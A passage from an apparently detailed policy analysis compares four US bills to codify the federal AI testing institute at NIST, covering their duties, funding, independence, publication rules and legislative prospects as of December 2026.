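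- Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June.

### What a statute would protect

If Congress established the institute by law, the Commerce Department would have to keep an office with the duties set out in that law until the law expired or Congress changed it.

H.R. 9363 would give the institute's director a place in any AI policy process that the president's own offices convene, and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That might have helped in June, when the president's order on testing cyber abilities did not mention the institute. The bill would also require the commerce secretary to report to two congressional committees every year on the institute's budget, goals and staffing gaps. The staffing information alone would be valuable, because outsiders can't currently tell how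 many technical people the institute has lost.

A statute would not protect the institute's funding, because an authorisation only permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, and a separate appropriation provides the money each year. Staff could still resign, and those on probation could still be dismissed easily. Companies could still refuse to hand over a model, because all four texts keep testing voluntary. None of the four gives the director a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal, so the institute could have lost Collin Burns and Chris Fall just as quickly under any of them.

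Officials could probably have stopped publication too, because H.R. 9363 says the director "may" publish an evaluation if the director thinks it appropriate. Putting that discretion in law would help, since Congress would know whom to question about a missing report. But the commerce secretary appoints the director, and a director who wanted to keep the job could decide to publish nothing.

### How the four texts differ

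The table compares the texts as their sponsors released them. For H.R. 9363, that means before the committee's amendments.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | Senate bill (S. 3952) | Lieu's bill (H.R. 8516) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test American and adversaries' frontier models; arrange voluntary tests, some of them classified; support standards | Similar tests, many other tasks, and licensing of private auditors | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI | Research how to measure AI; may also test models |
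| Hiring experts at special rates of pay | At most 15 people | No limit | Separate section on expanding this power | Keeps NIST's existing power for two more years |
| Publication | Director may publish evaluations | Must publish summaries of audit findings, with redactions | May release combined data that identifies no company | No rule on test results |
| Independence | Direct line to the National Security Council | Direct line to the National Security Council | No specific protection | Scientific-integrity rules, with anonymous reporting of violations |
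| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum in the institute's section | $10 million, for 2027 only |
| Expires | After 5 years | After 3 years | No end date in the institute's section | After 6 years |
| Overrides state AI laws | No | Yes, some of them | No such section | No such section |

Lieu's bill is the only one with a rule aimed at interference in the science. If an official told a tester to change a score, the tester could report it anonymously, and so could a student, a company or a member of the public. But it would also make the director of NIST, or someone he chose, the head of the institute. Arvind Raman's double job, which began as a stopgap, would become the normal arrangement. The bill also makes the institute's creation "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the institute might not be created if Congress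 passed the bill but provided no money.

The Great American AI Act draft provides the most money and assigns by far the most work. It gives the director 27 duties, including testing foreign models, finding ways to label AI-made images, studying the supply of computer chips and listing occupations that need more training. Many of these duties come from the Senate bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). With its present 20 to 30 employees, the institute would have about one person for each duty. H.R. 9363 is much better on this point because it keeps the institute mostly to testing, security and standards.

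All four texts also restrict what governments may do with companies' information. H.R. 9363 forbids the institute to publish information that a company has provided unless the company consents, but it is unclear whether this covers test scores. If the institute found that a company's unreleased model solved 45% of a set of cyber challenges, the institute would have produced that score itself, but the company could argue that the score came from access the company had granted. One sentence in the bill could settle this. Without it, the institute might need a company's permission to publish a report criticising that company.

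The Senate bill goes further by letting only the company and the institute see material that the company has marked confidential. Read strictly, this rule could shut out specialists from other agencies, such as those who helped the institute interpret o1's results in 2024.

### The committee vote in June

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June by 29 votes to none. According to the committee's record, it first adopted a substitute text from Obernolte that made "conforming and technical changes". Members then added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that do AI research. The last addition, from the California Democrat George Whitesides, would give the institute a clear reason to study the systems that companies use internally.

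The committee put off the question of funding. Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he conceded that nobody could yet know how much the institute needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 specially paid experts.

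Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more than $20 million, but he warned against authorising the institute in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". He probably feared that a larger sum would lose votes on the House floor. A unanimous vote for a cheap bill is therefore good evidence that both parties want the institute to exist, but weaker evidence that they would fund a much bigger one.

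### Kratsios on money and recruitment

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, appeared before the same committee on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. Obernolte asked him whether the institute had enough resources. "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," Kratsios replied, as quoted in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

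His explanation was mainly that the experts who can test these models could easily earn more at a company, so the institute had to be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". He seems to have meant short periods in government, so the institute would also need some long-serving staff to train each new group.

Kratsios's testimony is the clearest public sign that the White House would accept a larger institute. But he did not commit to a figure, and at the same hearing he said that overall federal funding for scientific research would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

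### What each sum could buy

The effect of $20 million or $100 million depends on how the institute divides it. Suppose it spends 60% on technical staff, 25% on computing, and 15% on security, travel, outside contracts and administration, and that each technical employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, or $400,000 if most are senior people whom companies also want to hire. These figures are assumptions and do not come from the institute's accounts.

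As a yardstick for computing, the METR and Redwood investigators used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts.

| Annual budget | Technical staff at $250,000 each | Technical staff at $400,000 each | Computing | Equivalent number of Hugging Face investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 24 | 15 | $2.5 million | 6 |
| $20 million | 48 | 30 | $5 million | 12 |
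| $100 million | 240 | 150 | $25 million | 62 |

With $20 million, the institute could keep one team on cyber tests, another on biology, and a few people to maintain the test software. It would have less than a quarter of UK AISI's present budget. With $100 million, it would have slightly more than UK AISI gets now, though perhaps not more than UK AISI will have once its new funding arrives.

The institute could not spend $100 million well in the first year, because it would have to hire perhaps 200 specialists and each round of hiring takes months. The draft Great American AI Act allows for this by letting unspent money carry over. H.R. 9363 has no such provision. The draft's $100 million would also have to cover the supervision of auditors and the rest of the 27 duties, so it would not pay for 240 testers.

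Obernolte's two withdrawn amendments make more sense together. H.R. 9363 lets the secretary pay 15 experts up to the vice president's salary, well above the limit for most civil servants. In the cheaper version of the example, those 15 could make up almost a third of the technical staff on a $20 million budget. On $100 million they would make up about one in 16, and the institute would have to fill the other posts at ordinary rates. Raising the budget without raising the limit of 15 could leave the institute with money for posts it can't fill.

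### Who supports codification

In October 2024, before the institute was first renamed, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits wrote to congressional leaders asking them to authorise it in statute by the end of that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised the letter, and leading AI developers signed it. Congress did not authorise the institute by that deadline.

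OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. The companies' support is genuine, but they also stand to benefit. H.R. 9363 would give them expert testing at public expense, a promise of confidentiality, and a ban on using their information to regulate them. These terms are reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but they also explain why a company might prefer this bill to almost any other AI law.

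Research groups tend to stress independence more. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages AI policy work at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would enact policy that served the public. Apart from Lieu's rules on scientific integrity, little in the four texts would help bring that about.

Members of Congress disagree mostly about what sponsors attach to the institute, and opponents of the institute itself are harder to find. The draft Great American AI Act would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). DLA Piper thought it could displace several state laws that impose duties on developers, including three written specifically for frontier developers. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal override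 a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Some supporters see the combination as a fair trade, in which companies accept federal rules in return for relief from different rules in every state. But a member who wants the institute and also wants to keep California's laws would have to vote for both the institute and the override of state laws, or against both. H.R. 9363 leaves state laws alone, which probably helped it win all 29 votes.

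### Whether NIST is the right home

One objection to codifying the institute is that Congress would be locking it into the wrong agency. NIST usually develops standards slowly and in public, by seeking agreement among the companies that will use them. Testing a dangerous model requires secrecy, may have to be done within days, and may produce results the company dislikes. Because NIST needs the industry's goodwill for all its other work, it might hesitate to press a developer for better access. If a statute placed the institute in NIST, a later administration would need an act of Congress to move it.

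The objection has some force, but the institute did its best work at NIST. Its staff found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent there, and companies gave them access partly because NIST doesn't regulate anyone. NIST is also good at measurement. The troubles of 2026 came mostly from decisions in the White House and the Commerce Department, and another Commerce office would have been just as exposed to them.

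The sponsors seem unsure where the institute should be housed. H.R. 9363 puts it in NIST but allows, and does not require, the secretary to study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it its own agency. The Great American AI Act draft requires the secretary to establish the institute but doesn't say that it must be in NIST.

Others would send the work to a different part of government. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers give the National Security Agency their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead with the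 release if the government missed its deadline.

This would solve the problem of access, which none of the four texts on the institute does. It would also give the main testing role to an intelligence agency that rarely explains its work and leave the Commerce Department to write the regulations. In September, progressives led by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence and a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

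### The fear of a future regulator

Opponents of regulation worry that a permanent office will look for more to do, and that Congress will find it easier to give new powers to an existing body than to create one. H.R. 9363 includes limits meant to address these worries. It gives the director no power to make or enforce rules, and a later provision repeats that nothing in the bill gives regulatory authority to anyone. The expiry date also forces Congress to review the institute after five years.

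The draft Great American AI Act shows that the worry has a basis. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A private auditor would check whether the developer followed the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. The institute would license the auditors, set their standards, read their reports and refer problems to the attorney general.

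That is a regulatory role, even though the auditors would inspect the companies and the attorney general would bring the cases. Whether it is bad depends on one's view of the companies. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on them. Someone who thinks the White House accord is too weak would see the draft as a way to fix the accord's main faults, since the government would decide who counted as an independent auditor and would receive the results.

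The draft also lets the institute charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the money without a further appropriation. This is the only provision in the four texts that would give the institute income Congress did not have to renew every year. The fees would also make the institute partly dependent on the industry, although companies could not withhold them if they disliked a report.

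H.R. 9363 would bar any government from using a company's information to regulate the related activity, which could make it harder to act on the institute's findings. Suppose the institute tests an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement and concludes that it can help a novice make a weapon. The Commerce Department might want to block the model, as it did with two Anthropic models in June. If a court treated such a block as regulation, the department might be unable to rely on what the company had given the institute and have to find other evidence. Congress could make an exception for serious threats to national security, but companies might then share less.

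### Where the bills stand in December 2026

There is no public sign that the full House has voted on H.R. 9363 since the committee approved it. Obernolte and Trahan turned the audit and transparency part of their larger draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on that bill after the House sent it to two committees on 23 July.

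The partnership behind the bill may be breaking up. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in late November that Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress began.

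The annual defence bill is the most likely way to do that quickly, because Congress has to deal with it every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of a defence bill, and three of the four texts would amend that Act. The House has passed its version of this year's bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lau and colleagues described a strong push in November to add limits on selling AI chips to China. There seems to be no public evidence that either chamber has added the institute to the bill.

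Funding for 2027 is also unsettled. The agreement for 2026 set a minimum for NIST's other AI research but gave the institute only "up to" $10 million, in the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, so NIST could have spent less on the institute without breaking the agreement.

The House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 spending bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) reports that the bill would give NIST around $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026. It isn't clear how much of that would go to the institute. The fiscal year began on 1 October, and in mid-November Senate appropriators were still publishing proposals for it. If the institute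 grew while NIST's budget shrank, it would have to take money from colleagues who test other things, which would make it unpopular at NIST.

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count, so they will control both chambers when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Every bill that the old Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and the committee's 29–0 vote will have no legal effect. Somebody will have to introduce the bill again, and Obernolte will be in the minority.

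The new majority could move a simple bill on the institute through the House Science Committee again within weeks. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the committee, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment, FedScoop reported. In the Senate, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto anything that reached him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicted pressure for laws on frontier models but called their scope and timing uncertain because of divided government.

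Larger plans could also hold up the institute's authorization. Members who would vote for a testing office may prefer to save it for a bill that also covers mandatory audits, state laws and worker protections, because a popular measure can help a controversial one pass. H.R. 9363 would be easier to pass by itself. Even if the new Congress passed it in the spring, any extra money would probably not arrive before the fiscal year that starts in October 2027.
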